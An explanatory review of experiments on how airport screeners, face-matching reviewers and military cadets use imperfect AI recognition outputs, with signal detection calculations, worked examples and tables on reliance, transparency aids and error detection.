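# How people use imperfect AI recognition in security decisions, and whether transparency aids help

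## What decisions, systems and measures are involved?

A recognition system is software that classifies what an image shows. Airports use them to search X-ray images of cabin bags for explosives, and border agencies use them to compare a traveller's face with a stored photograph. Armed forces are adopting what the Australian Army Research Centre calls vision AI, which detects and tracks items on a screen and labels each one, for example as a building, vehicle or person. All of these systems make errors, so a human reviewer often sees the system's output (a label, alarm, score or marked area) and decides whether to act on it.

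Researchers study this arrangement mostly by showing reviewers a series of images with AI outputs that are sometimes wrong. They count how often people follow the right outputs and catch the wrong ones. Many experiments also test whether it helps to add information to the output, such as a probability or a second view of the bag. The tasks vary widely in how closely they resemble the real job, and some common measures are easy to misread.

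### A bag, a pair of faces, an aircraft

In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) simulated airport bag screening with 112 working screeners from an international airport. Screeners saw one bag at a time, in colour and from two viewpoints about 90 degrees apart, and had 15 seconds to click "OK" or "NOT OK". On some images, a simulated support system drew a red frame around an area that might contain explosives. Screeners also had to find guns and knives, which the system did not look for. It could therefore produce a miscue, an alarm that marks a harmless object while a threat such as a knife lies elsewhere in the bag.

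At a real checkpoint, a rejected bag goes to a second screener, who tests it for traces of explosive or opens it. According to Issue 25 (2021) of *Science & Security*, the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss research centre for security screening, most countries send every bag with an explosives alarm straight to this second search, so the first screener has no say over the alarm. Screeners' judgement of the system matters in the way these experiments test only where they may clear alarms on screen.

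Face-matching software converts two photographs into numerical templates, computes a similarity score from them, and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers a paper booklet with one pair of faces on each page. In two groups' booklets, green pages carried the label "same person" and orange pages the label "different people". One of these groups read that the labels came from a computer, and the other that they came from a human. A control group saw grey pages with no label. The volunteers then gave their own judgement on a seven-point scale, from absolute certainty that the faces belonged to different people to absolute certainty that they belonged to the same person.

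In the military experiments, the reviewer looks at a figure or vehicle instead of a bag and must call it friend or foe. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy to sort aircraft by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds for each partly obscured picture. After answering, they received a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

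Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a looser simulation. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with an enemy or an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot agree or disagree, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Nothing visible in the final image showed the right answer, so participants had to rely on their memory of the symbol. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not mean to model real target identification. The task tells us more about how people take advice when unsure than about whether a trained analyst can see that a label is wrong.

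### Hits, misses and the two ways of being good at a task

A yes-or-no detection decision has four possible outcomes. If a bag holds a threat, "yes" is a hit and "no" is a miss. If it holds none, "yes" is a false alarm and "no" is a correct rejection. These terms apply to the system alone, the reviewer alone and the two together. For example, when a reviewer clears a bag that the system wrongly flagged, the system has made a false alarm but the pair has made a correct rejection.

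Face-matching researchers usually count "same person" as the yes answer, so a false alarm means wrongly matching two different people. For an officer checking passports, however, the rare and dangerous case is an impostor, whose face does not match the document. Prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target, so in identity checks it means the share of mismatches.

A screener can raise the hit rate (the share of threats found) simply by rejecting more bags, which raises the false alarm rate (the share of harmless bags rejected) as well. Signal detection theory separates this from real skill. It supposes that every image yields some amount of evidence for a target, that images with a target yield more on average, and that the viewer says yes whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The cut-off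 is the criterion, c. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate FA:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion to its point on a standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means that a person does no better than guessing. The value of c is positive when the person is reluctant to say yes and negative when they say it readily.

A recent face experiment gives real numbers to put in. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had scored as highly alike. The reviewers answered "same person" to 67% of the true pairs and to 8.5% of the false matches that only a fairly lenient threshold lets through. That gives a d′ of 1.81 and a criterion of 0.46: they could tell the pairs apart reasonably well, and they leaned towards "different people". The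 distinction matters because a label or a probability can move the criterion, making people say "same" more often across the board, without improving their eye for the faces at all. (Sensitivities also let researchers calculate how well two judges ought to do together.)

Software also has a criterion, which is its threshold. Face recognition operators usually choose the threshold by its false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as a match. Edakoth and colleagues used rates from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 1,000,000. The stricter settings matter most when the system searches a gallery of stored photographs, since a search through 10,000 photographs at 1 in 1,000 would return about ten wrong people. Similarity scores have no common scale, so scores from different vendors' products cannot be compared, and a score is not the probability that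 two faces match.

### A thousand bags

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 bags hold a threat, and that a system catches 90% of threats and flags 10% of harmless bags. It flags 18 of the threats and misses two. It also flags 98 of the 980 harmless bags. So 18 of its 116 alarms are correct, or about 16%. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV). The system marks the remaining 884 bags "clear" and is right about 882 of them, or over 99%.

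The system is therefore nearly always right when it raises no alarm and usually wrong when it raises one, so its overall accuracy of 90% is a poor guide to either case. A system that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate on these bags.

Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. In the table, only the threshold changes. The system's sensitivity stays at d′ = 2.56, and the evidence is assumed to follow normal curves of equal width.

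| Threshold | Threats caught, of 20 | Harmless bags flagged, of 980 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16 | 42 | 28% |
| As in the example | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Lenient | 19 | 176 | 10% |

Even at the strict setting, which misses four threats, most alarms are false. Harmless bags outnumber threats by 49 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

Experiments seldom use such low prevalence. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested 18 students on simulated subway baggage, and one of the simulated systems had the same hit and false-alarm rates as the example, 90% and 10%. But 30 of every 100 images held a forbidden item, so the system raised 27 true alarms and 7 false ones, for a PPV of 79%. Participants using that system therefore had much more reason to believe an alarm than a screener in the thousand-bag example,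 even though the two systems are equally sensitive.

The gap also appears with professional screeners. CASRA tested a simulated explosives detector with a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, which were typical of the machines then in use. In the study, 30% of its alarms were correct (a PPV of 0.3). CASRA reports that only 1 to 2% of checkpoint images contain explosives, and nearly all of these are simulated explosives that airports insert as tests. At that prevalence, only about 4 to 8% of the detector's alarms would be correct. People who see mostly false alarms tend to dismiss true ones too, so the prevalence an experimenter chooses can affect how participants behave.

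### Following the system too much or too little

Overreliance means following a wrong AI output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Both depend on whether the output was correct, so counting how often people agree with the AI measures neither.

Two reviewers of the thousand bags can each agree with 900 of the system's outputs but differ in accuracy. A reviewer who rejects exactly the 100 wrong outputs gets every bag right, while one who accepts all 100 wrong outputs and rejects 100 correct ones gets 80% of the bags right.

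A measure common in baggage research has the same weakness. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) defines *compliance* as the share of the system's alarms for which the person answers that the bag is not OK, whether or not the alarm was correct. The matching measure for "no target" outputs is called *reliance*, which can cause confusion. In the thousand-bag example, a flawless reviewer would comply with 18 of the 116 alarms. That reviewer would be using the system perfectly, but a compliance rate of 16% would look like disregard for it.

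Splitting the cases by whether the output was right solves most of this, but one ambiguity remains. A reviewer who gives the same wrong answer as the system may have followed it or may have made the same mistake independently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 dealt with this problem by asking for an answer before the advice and another after it. The informative cases are those where the first answer and the advice differ. In these cases, the person should switch if only the system is right and keep their answer if only they are right. Researchers need to measure how often people do each, because someone who always switches will be correct whenever only the system is right but wrong whenever only their first answer was.

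Kahn and colleagues used this design with the aircraft. They counted only the easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to determine the answer. In the harder rounds, a feature was entirely hidden, and a cadet who accepted bad advice could not check it. Howard and colleagues did not ask for a first answer. In each labelled group, half the volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person" and the other half saw it labelled "different people", so any difference in their judgements had to come from the label.

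### What designers add to the output

A transparency aid is anything shown with the AI's output to help the reviewer judge whether that output is right. The aids in these experiments fall into four kinds.

A number can describe the current case, such as a 70% probability that this bag holds a weapon, or the system's performance over many cases, such as a hit rate of 75%. Words can convey the same information less precisely. Zhou's graded alarm kept the plain alarm's "Danger" and "Safe" messages and added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less confident outputs. In the version with 90% accuracy, 24 of 27 "Danger" messages were correct, compared with only 3 of 7 "Warning" messages, a difference the plain alarm does not show.

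Alternative images show the reviewer the same scene in another form, such as a view from a different angle, a 3D scan or a thermal picture. Unlike the other aids, they can supply evidence independent of the system's conclusion.

Marked regions show where the system found something. The 2019 baggage experiment let participants choose between a frame around the whole bag with the word "Target" above it and a frame around the suspicious object. The tighter frame gives the reviewer a specific object to check, but it also makes miscues possible. The United States Army examined similar markings for soldiers' headsets in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022).

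Explanations describe how the system reached its output. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment on choosing uncrewed vehicles for missions, varied explanations separately from confidence figures. One display showed how much weight the decision aid gave to each vehicle's capabilities, and a fuller one also showed how it made its calculations. The task did not involve image recognition, but few studies separate explanations from confidence figures as clearly.

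Real displays combine these types of information. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, participants who chose to review a system's report of troop movements received three pieces of the satellite data and a statement of the system's confidence. If this combination helps, the experiment cannot show which part caused the improvement.

### Why the systems are often fake and the errors planted

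Many of these experiments simulate the AI instead of running a real recognition system. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this, and the practice is also common in security research. In Zhou's method, the experimenter picks a sensitivity, a criterion and a prevalence, calculates from them how many images in a hundred should receive each message, and attaches the messages to images accordingly. Huegli and colleagues merged images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of real passenger bags, then placed the red frames by hand with the help of former screeners, so that the simulated system caught 48 of 64 bombs and raised 32 false alarms across 534 bags.

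Experimenters plant errors mainly because real ones are scarce where they matter most. In the thousand-bag example, the system misses two threats, far too few to learn how a screener handles a miss. Planting errors gives every participant enough of them. It also lets experimenters show the same image once with a correct output and once with a wrong one, or change the system's quality midway. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) lowered the quality of the advice for part of the session.

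Planting errors in the AI's advice has two drawbacks. Advice that is right or wrong at random, as in the drone task, carries no information, so participants gain nothing by following it, whereas a real system that is usually right deserves more deference. Random errors also fall on easy and hard images alike, while real face recognition errors concentrate on people who look very similar, whom human reviewers also struggle to tell apart. Edakoth and colleagues instead searched almost nine million comparisons for false matches that four commercial algorithms would actually make. They showed people these pairs without any algorithm's verdict, so their experiment measures how hard real errors are to see, but not how much a verdict would sway them.

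## Do people with an imperfect recognition system decide better than the system alone?

People usually make more accurate decisions with a good recognition system than without it, but less accurate ones than if they had accepted every output. A reviewer and a system make partly different mistakes, so together they could be more accurate than either is alone, but in most experiments they are not. Researchers can use signal detection theory to calculate how much accuracy reviewers lose.

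### The best that two judges can do

Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5, a system has a sensitivity of 2.0, and half the images contain a target. If both use a neutral criterion, each is right on a proportion Φ(d′/2) of the images, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The reviewer alone is therefore right on 77% of images and the system alone on 84%.

Now let the two pool their evidence instead of just their verdicts, and assume that the random part of one judge's evidence is unrelated to the random part of the other's. The best method is to add the two together, weighting each by the judge's sensitivity. With weights d₁ and d₂, the average total for targets lies d₁² + d₂² above the average for non-targets, and the random variation in the total has a standard deviation of √(d₁² + d₂²). Dividing the distance by the variation gives the combined sensitivity:

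d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

In the example this comes to 2.5, which means 89% correct. The reviewer is clearly the weaker judge but still adds five percentage points.

That gain shrinks if the same images mislead both judges. Let ρ be the correlation between their evidence among images of the same kind (all targets, or all non-targets). The best combined sensitivity is then:

d′ = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

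With ρ at 0.5, the pair reaches a d′ of 2.08 and gets 85% right, barely better than the system alone. At 0.75 the formula gives exactly 2.0, so the reviewer adds nothing. This happens whenever ρ equals the weaker judge's sensitivity divided by the stronger's. (Beyond that point the formula shows a gain again, but only if the weaker judge's evidence counts in reverse, which no real reviewer would do.)

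### When the reviewer sees only "yes" or "no"

Most systems in these experiments show the reviewer a verdict but not the evidence behind it. The reviewer can still use the verdict well by requiring less evidence to report a target after a "yes" and more after a "no". *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement on aided detection, gives formulas for the best shift when both kinds of error are equally bad.

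In the example, the system flags 84.1% of targets and 15.9% of non-targets. Since half the images contain a target, the probability p of a target is 84.1% after a "yes" and 15.9% after a "no". The best criterion, measured from the neutral point, is:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

Here d′ is the reviewer's own sensitivity of 1.5, so the criterion should move to −1.11 after a "yes" and to +1.11 after a "no". With those settings, the reviewer says "yes" to Φ(0.75 + 1.11), or 97%, of the targets that the system flagged. For the targets that the system missed, the figure is Φ(0.75 − 1.11), or 36%. The overall hit rate is the average of the two, weighted by how often each case arises:

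0.841 × 0.969 + 0.159 × 0.359 = 0.872

The numbers for non-targets mirror these, so the pair is right on 87% of all images.

Out of 1,000 images, the system alone gets 841 right and 159 wrong. The ideal reviewer corrects 57 of the errors but wrongly overrules 26 correct outputs, which leaves 872 right and 102 of the system's errors uncorrected. A reviewer who follows a wrong output is therefore not necessarily careless, because trying to catch more errors would mean overruling too many correct outputs.

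A graded output, such as a score, could in principle give the reviewer the evidence that a plain verdict leaves out. If it included all of that evidence and the reviewer weighed it perfectly, the reviewer and system together would reach the 89% calculated earlier, or about 22 more correct decisions per 1,000. That gain is small even in theory, and *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) found that people did not achieve it.

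### Closer to a coin flip

People could combine their own judgement with a system's in many ways that are simpler than the ideal. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) modelled several of these ways and compared each model's predictions with people's results. The table applies some of these models to the reviewer and system from the example.

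| How the pair decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| The reviewer ignores the system | 77% |
| When they disagree, a coin flip decides | 81% |
| The reviewer defers to the system on 84% of images, matching its accuracy | 83% |
| The system always decides, being the better judge | 84% |
| The reviewer shifts the criterion ideally after each "yes" or "no" | 87% |
| The reviewer weighs the system's full evidence ideally | 89% |

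Settling disagreements by coin flip gives an accuracy exactly halfway between the reviewer's and the system's. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system would do better by always deferring to it.

In the 2017 experiments, participants judged whether orange or blue dots were more common in squares filled with both. An aid that was right 93% of the time helped them, but their sensitivity with it was well short of the ideal and closest to that of the two least efficient models Bartlett and McCarley tested.

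*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2022) made the same comparison with X-ray images. Participants searched coloured images of passenger bags for a knife, with and without an aid that was again right 93% of the time and displayed its result as text. Across three experiments, the researchers varied when the result appeared relative to the image, how certain the target was, and how many bags contained one. None of these changes made much difference. Performance stayed closest to the least efficient model, in which the person defers to the aid half the time, and it fell further below the ideal than it had with the dots.

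Someone who would get 77% of the bags right alone would get 85% right by deferring to this aid half the time. That is a clear improvement, but it is eight points below the 93% they would get by always following the aid.

People may adjust their judgment slightly after every output rather than choosing at random whether to follow the system. Bartlett and McCarley point out that in earlier experiments, people moved their criterion in the right direction after each output, but not far enough. In the worked example, a reviewer who shifted by only about a sixth of the ideal distance would also get 81% right. Overall accuracy therefore cannot distinguish someone who sometimes defers completely from someone who always defers a little, though both give a good system too little weight.

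### Faces: better than alone, worse than the software

The fullest evidence on this comes from face matching. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five experiments with people recruited online in the United Kingdom, with 38 to 53 in each group. Everyone first judged 84 pairs of faces without the system, half of them showing the same person. They then judged another 84 pairs with the system's verdict on each, "same" or "different", shown on the screen, while a control group saw that the system was offline. The instructions asked people to correct the system when they thought it was wrong.

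The verdicts came from a real neural network, but it had made no errors on these pairs, so the researchers planted some. In most of the experiments, they planted them on the pairs whose scores were nearest the network's threshold. These errors are more realistic than random ones because the network was closest to making a mistake on those pairs.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is the halfway point, which is the result you would expect from flipping a coin on every disagreement.

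| Simulated system | System alone | People alone | People with system | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy disclosed | 97.6 | 75.5 | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| Accuracy disclosed, similarity score shown | 97.6 | 76.2 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| Accuracy disclosed | 92.9 | 76.6 | 84.0 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy not disclosed | 92.9 | 74.3 | 81.2 | 83.6 |
| Wrong on pairs that people find easy | 90.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 | 82.9 |
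| Wrong on pairs that people find hard | 90.5 | 76.5 | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| Poor system, accuracy disclosed | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 64.4 |
| Poor system, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 65.4 |

With every good system, people improved by about 7 to 10 points but still scored below the system. The control groups hardly changed between the two halves, so practice does not explain the improvement. With the good systems, the results also lie at or a little below the halfway point. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, a formal reanalysis of the same data that again placed people closest to the least efficient models.

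In the first row, the system was wrong on two of the 84 pairs, so a reviewer could add at most two correct answers. People got about 70 pairs right, compared with the system's 82, so they must have overruled at least 12 of its correct answers on average. They did this even though they had been correctly told in the instructions that the system would be right 97.6% of the time.

People had the best chance of beating the easy-error system, which was wrong only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Someone who corrected these errors at that rate and accepted the system's other verdicts would have scored about 99%. Carragher and Hancock expected people using this system to beat it, but they did not. Here too, people overruled correct verdicts, and they were less accurate on the easy pairs when the system mislabelled them than when they had no help.

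People did not simply follow the two poor systems. Following a coin flip would have lowered their accuracy by about ten points, but they lost almost nothing. This held even when the instructions said only that the system would be right on "most" trials, so people must have judged its quality partly from what they saw. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), Bartlett and McCarley likewise found that aids with 85% or 96% reliability improved people's discrimination, while one with 60% reliability did not. Even the best possible use of a 60%-reliable aid would raise the accuracy of the reviewer in the worked example only from 77% to 79%. Ignoring a poor system is therefore nearly the right thing to do, and people go wrong mainly by partly ignoring good systems too.

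### Does trusting the system more close the gap?

If people lose accuracy by overruling a good system, those who trust it more should lose less. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested this with 160 people in the United States. Participants judged 40 pairs of faces on their own, then 40 with a system that was right on 38 of them. Before using the system, they saw three example verdicts, one of them wrong, and rated their trust in it and their confidence in their own ability.

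People's average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, still below the system's 95% but closer to it than a coin flip would bring them. The 130 people who said they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 points, compared with about 6 for the 30 who did not. People whose trust in the system exceeded their self-confidence also achieved more of their possible improvement, although the correlation was moderate (0.32).

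Participants who trusted the system corrected fewer of its two errors than those who did not (1.06 on average, against 1.33), although both groups had been equally good at such pairs when working alone. Across all participants, people corrected about one error on average and overruled two or three correct verdicts. More trust reduces the number of correct verdicts overruled, which account for most of the loss, but people who trusted the system completely would only match its 95% accuracy.

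Some people did beat the system. With its help, 22 participants made one error and 15 made none. These high scorers had tended to be better than average at matching faces alone, and people who trusted the system more also tended to be more accurate in the assisted half. Carragher and colleagues suggest that employers might select reviewers for both matching ability and trust in the system. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Luck could have strongly affected scores on a single set of 40 pairs, and these data don't show that the 15 would repeat their perfect scores. The three people who made no errors in the unaided half each made between one and three with the system's help.

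People also seemed to expect that their involvement would reduce accuracy. They had read that the system was 95% accurate, but on average they predicted that they would score 81.5% with its help. Only 12 of the 160 people expected to do better than the system.

### Bombs inside laptops

Airport screeners have training that these volunteers lack, and some of their errors have much worse consequences than others. Some airports now let passengers leave laptops in their bags, which speeds up the queue but makes the X-ray images more cluttered. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) examined whether an explosives detector would still help under these conditions, in a test with 98 screeners.

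Each screener saw 384 images, of which 16 contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife, all built into laptops or other electrical devices. One group saw the devices in separate trays and had no detector. A second group also saw them in trays, but had a simulated detector that drew red frames around possible explosives. A third group had the same detector but saw the devices inside packed bags. The detector marked 12 of the 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms.

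| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged bombs that screeners confirmed as threats | 58% | 46% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners found | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs found (calculated from the rows above) | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs flagged by the detector alone | 75% | 75% |

When the devices were in trays, screeners found more bombs with the detector than without it, but still far fewer than the detector had marked. They found even fewer when the devices stayed in the bags. When the task was harder, screeners dismissed more of the correct alarms and noticed fewer of the bombs that the detector had missed.

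Some of the drop comes from a shift in criterion, because screeners also rejected fewer harmless items when the devices were in bags. The experiment had no group that searched packed bags without a detector, so it shows that people did much worse than the detector on packed bags, but not how much the detector helped them. A bomb built into a laptop is also unusually hard to see, because the casing hides the wires and detonator that screeners learn to look for.

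In the tray group, screeners cleared about 87% of the harmless images that the detector had flagged, but they also let through five of the 12 bombs it had found. They were right on roughly 37 of the 46 flagged images. Accepting every alarm would have been right on 12, so their review roughly tripled the accuracy of decisions on flagged images.

### What a reviewer needs in order to add accuracy

All these results follow from one piece of bookkeeping. Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil. If the system is right on a share A of cases, the reviewer corrects a share r of its errors, and the reviewer overrules a share s of its correct outputs, the condition is:

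(1 − A) × r > A × s

To improve on a system that is right 84% of the time, a reviewer must correct a share of its errors more than 5.3 times as large as the share of its correct outputs they overrule. At 95% accuracy the ratio is 19, and at 97.6% it is about 41. A more accurate system leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to overrule, so a reviewer who improves one system's results can worsen those of its more accurate successor.

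A also differs by type of output. In the tray experiment, only about a quarter of the alarms were correct, so a reviewer could easily improve accuracy by clearing some of them, whereas the detector was right about nearly everything it left unmarked. Automated passport gates resemble the alarm case because staff deal with the travellers the gate has refused, most of whom are likely to be genuine.

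Meeting the condition requires evidence that the system lacks. Carragher and Hancock measured how much the faces that were difficult for people were also difficult for the neural network. For pairs showing the same person, the correlation between the network's score and the share of people answering correctly was 0.56. For pairs showing different people, it was weaker, at −0.27. It is negative because a high score on these pairs means that the network came close to a false match. These figures are not the ρ in the formula, because they average over many people, and a single reviewer's judgements contain more private noise. But they show that reviewers tend to be weakest on some of the same pairs that are difficult for the software, especially when two photographs of one person look different. A physical search of a bag can contribute much more, because a test for traces of explosive does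 not depend on the X-ray image.

The reviewer must also know when to trust their own judgement over the system's. People have little insight into their general skill with faces, and in the 2024 study their self-confidence was practically unrelated to accuracy. Confidence about a particular pair of faces is a better guide, according to earlier work that Carragher and Hancock cite, and this is the kind a reviewer needs when deciding whether to overrule the system. They also cite studies in which researchers collected human and algorithm judgements separately and averaged them by formula. The averages were more accurate than either source alone, so the information for a better joint decision seems to exist, but the gain tends to disappear when the person has to combine the judgements themselves.

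Accuracy, however, counts every error the same. In the thousand-bag example, the system alone makes 900 correct decisions and misses two threats. Suppose a reviewer accepts all of its alarms but also rejects 40 of the bags it cleared, and finds one of the missed threats among them. The reviewer and the system together are now right on 862 bags, so they are well below the system's accuracy alone. But an airport may consider 39 unnecessary searches worthwhile to stop one weapon, and a border agency could reason the same way about catching an impostor.

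When a miss does more harm than a false alarm, the formula for the best criterion can account for this by multiplying (1 − p)/p by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss, which makes the reviewer readier to say "yes". The simplest version is to reject an item if either the reviewer or the system flags it. For the pair in the first worked example, this rule is right on 81% of images, no better than settling disagreements with a coin flip, but it catches 96% of the targets, compared with 84% for the system alone. It also flags 35% of the harmless images, so it makes sense only where the second check takes little time or money.

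Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger recommend such a rule for explosives, under which every alarm leads to a bag search and screeners cannot clear it on screen. In their experiment, where screeners could dismiss alarms, they found 54% of the bombs when devices were in trays and 39% when devices were in bags. If screeners treated unflagged images the same way under the recommended rule, those figures would rise to 85% and about 80%.

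## How often do people catch the system's errors?

People who judge photographs without knowing what the software decided can spot most of its false matches. They spot fewer when the software's wrong answer appears beside the faces, and in one experiment they missed about half. Whether relying on that answer is a mistake depends on how well they can judge the faces themselves and how accurate they have reason to think the system is.

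### Face pairs that fool commercial software

Edakoth and colleagues took real false matches from four similarly accurate algorithms and had 801 reviewers judge them without seeing a verdict. They sorted the pairs into three bands by the strictest threshold each would pass. Pairs in the lowest band pass a threshold that allows 1 false match in 1,000 comparisons, but not one that allows 1 in 10,000. Pairs in the highest band pass at 1 in 100,000 but not at 1 in 1,000,000. The table gives the share of false matches that reviewers caught, calculated from the published sensitivity and criterion for each algorithm.

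| Algorithm | Lowest band (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | Middle band (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | Highest band (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 90% | 84% |
| B | 93% | 89% | 76% |
| C | 89% | 89% | 71% |
| D | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| All four | 91% | 90% | 79% |

Reviewers did almost as well in the middle band as in the lowest, but clearly worse in the highest. At the strictest setting, the share of errors they missed more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%, so the share they caught fell from 91.5% to 79%. Edakoth and colleagues therefore misdescribe their data when they write that detection "dropped by more than half" at this setting.

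Some features of the experiment make these rates look better than they would be at a border. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as catching the error. Nine of each reviewer's 12 pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different". Reviewers also failed to confirm a third of the pairs that did show the same person. However, the researchers chose the most similar pairs in each band, so reviewers would probably catch more of the errors in the band as a whole.

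The differences between algorithms are less certain than the differences between bands. About 200 people reviewed each algorithm's errors, but all of them saw the same three pairs from each band. One unusually close pair of lookalikes could explain much of the gap between algorithms A and C. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider how easily people can catch an algorithm's errors as well as how many it makes. That seems sensible, but a buyer would need to test many more than three pairs.

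### Why stricter thresholds leave harder errors

Raising the threshold removes the false matches with the lowest similarity scores first. These tend to be the pairs that people can also tell apart, so the remaining false matches are the closest lookalikes.

The next table is based on a hypothetical million comparisons between different people. It shows the results of applying the catch rates for all four algorithms to the false matches that would reach a reviewer at each threshold. I assume that the one pair in a million that passes the strictest threshold is as hard to judge as the others in the highest band.

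| Threshold allows | False matches to review | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 912 | 88 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 89 | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The reviewer catches a smaller share of errors at the strictest setting, but far fewer get through. The algorithms studied also missed few true matches, at most about 1% at any threshold. An agency therefore has no reason to choose a lenient threshold just to give its reviewers easier errors.

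Hard errors become common again when the software searches a very large gallery. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, a search through 10 million photographs would return about ten wrong people. Edakoth and colleagues had too few photographs to find enough false matches beyond that threshold, but they expect reviewers to do even worse on those matches.

### What a wrong label adds

In practice, a reviewer usually knows what the software decided. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) imitated the work of staff who supervise automated passport gates. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of faces, of which 195 showed the same person. Each pair had a label that read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved".

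The instructions in the first experiment told students to ignore the labels. The instructions in the second said that most labels were right but some were wrong, so students should check each pair carefully. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Instruction and type of pair | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore labels, same person | 81 | 76 | 72 |
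| Ignore labels, different people | 69 | 63 | 61 |
| Check each pair, same person | 85 | 74 | 66 |
| Check each pair, different people | 70 | 69 | 48 |

Students could not fully ignore the labels even when they tried, and the labels influenced them more when the instructions told them to check. The last row represents an impostor at a passport gate. A correct "different" label hardly helped students reject impostors, but a wrong "same" label lowered their success by 21 percentage points compared with no verdict. These percentages are rough because each student saw only three impostor pairs with a wrong label.

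The third experiment tested what happens after the system has built up a good record. Wrong labels appeared only in the final third of the session, and during the first third students learned after each answer whether they were right. In the final third, accuracy on true pairs was 25 points lower with wrong labels than with right ones, and accuracy on impostors was 39 points lower. The 39-point gap is less certain because each student saw only one impostor with a wrong label, making 30 such judgements in all. Students were reliably worse at rejecting wrong labels than those in the first experiment, who had tried to ignore the labels, but not reliably worse than those in the second.

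Real gates should be wrong less often than these labels were. Fysh and Bindemann cite estimates from Frontex, the European Union's border agency, that gates would accept impostors on 0.1% of trials and wrongly reject 5% to 10% of genuine travellers. They also cite reports that gates perform worse in use. Staff may watch up to seven gates at once, while the students compared one pair of faces at a time.

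In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), Kokje, Lermer and colleagues ran Facenet, an openly available neural network, on 200 face pairs and showed people its actual verdicts, 92.9% of which were right. In the first experiment, 94 people performed 19.3% better when the verdict was right than when it was wrong. With wrong verdicts, they also did worse than their average without any verdict.

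Part of that difference may come from the faces rather than the verdicts. Only 14 pairs had wrong verdicts, and pairs that a network gets wrong may also be difficult for people. The average without verdicts came mostly from pairs that the network had judged correctly. Fysh and Bindemann avoided this problem by giving the same pair a right label for some students and a wrong one for others, so their results isolate the effect of the label better. However, they planted the errors instead of using ones made by a real system.

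### Missed targets and false alarms

Students in the second labelling experiment corrected 66% of wrong "different" labels but only 48% of wrong "same" labels. They were therefore more likely to correct the rejection of a genuine traveller than the acceptance of an impostor.

Baggage screening shows a larger difference between the two kinds of error. In the experiment with laptops in trays, airport screeners cleared about 87% of the harmless images that the explosives detector had flagged, but found only 40% of the bombs it had missed. A false alarm on a baggage image gives the screener a marked object to inspect. After a miss, the screener has no clue that anything is wrong and must search the whole bag. (A miscue can cause both problems at once.)

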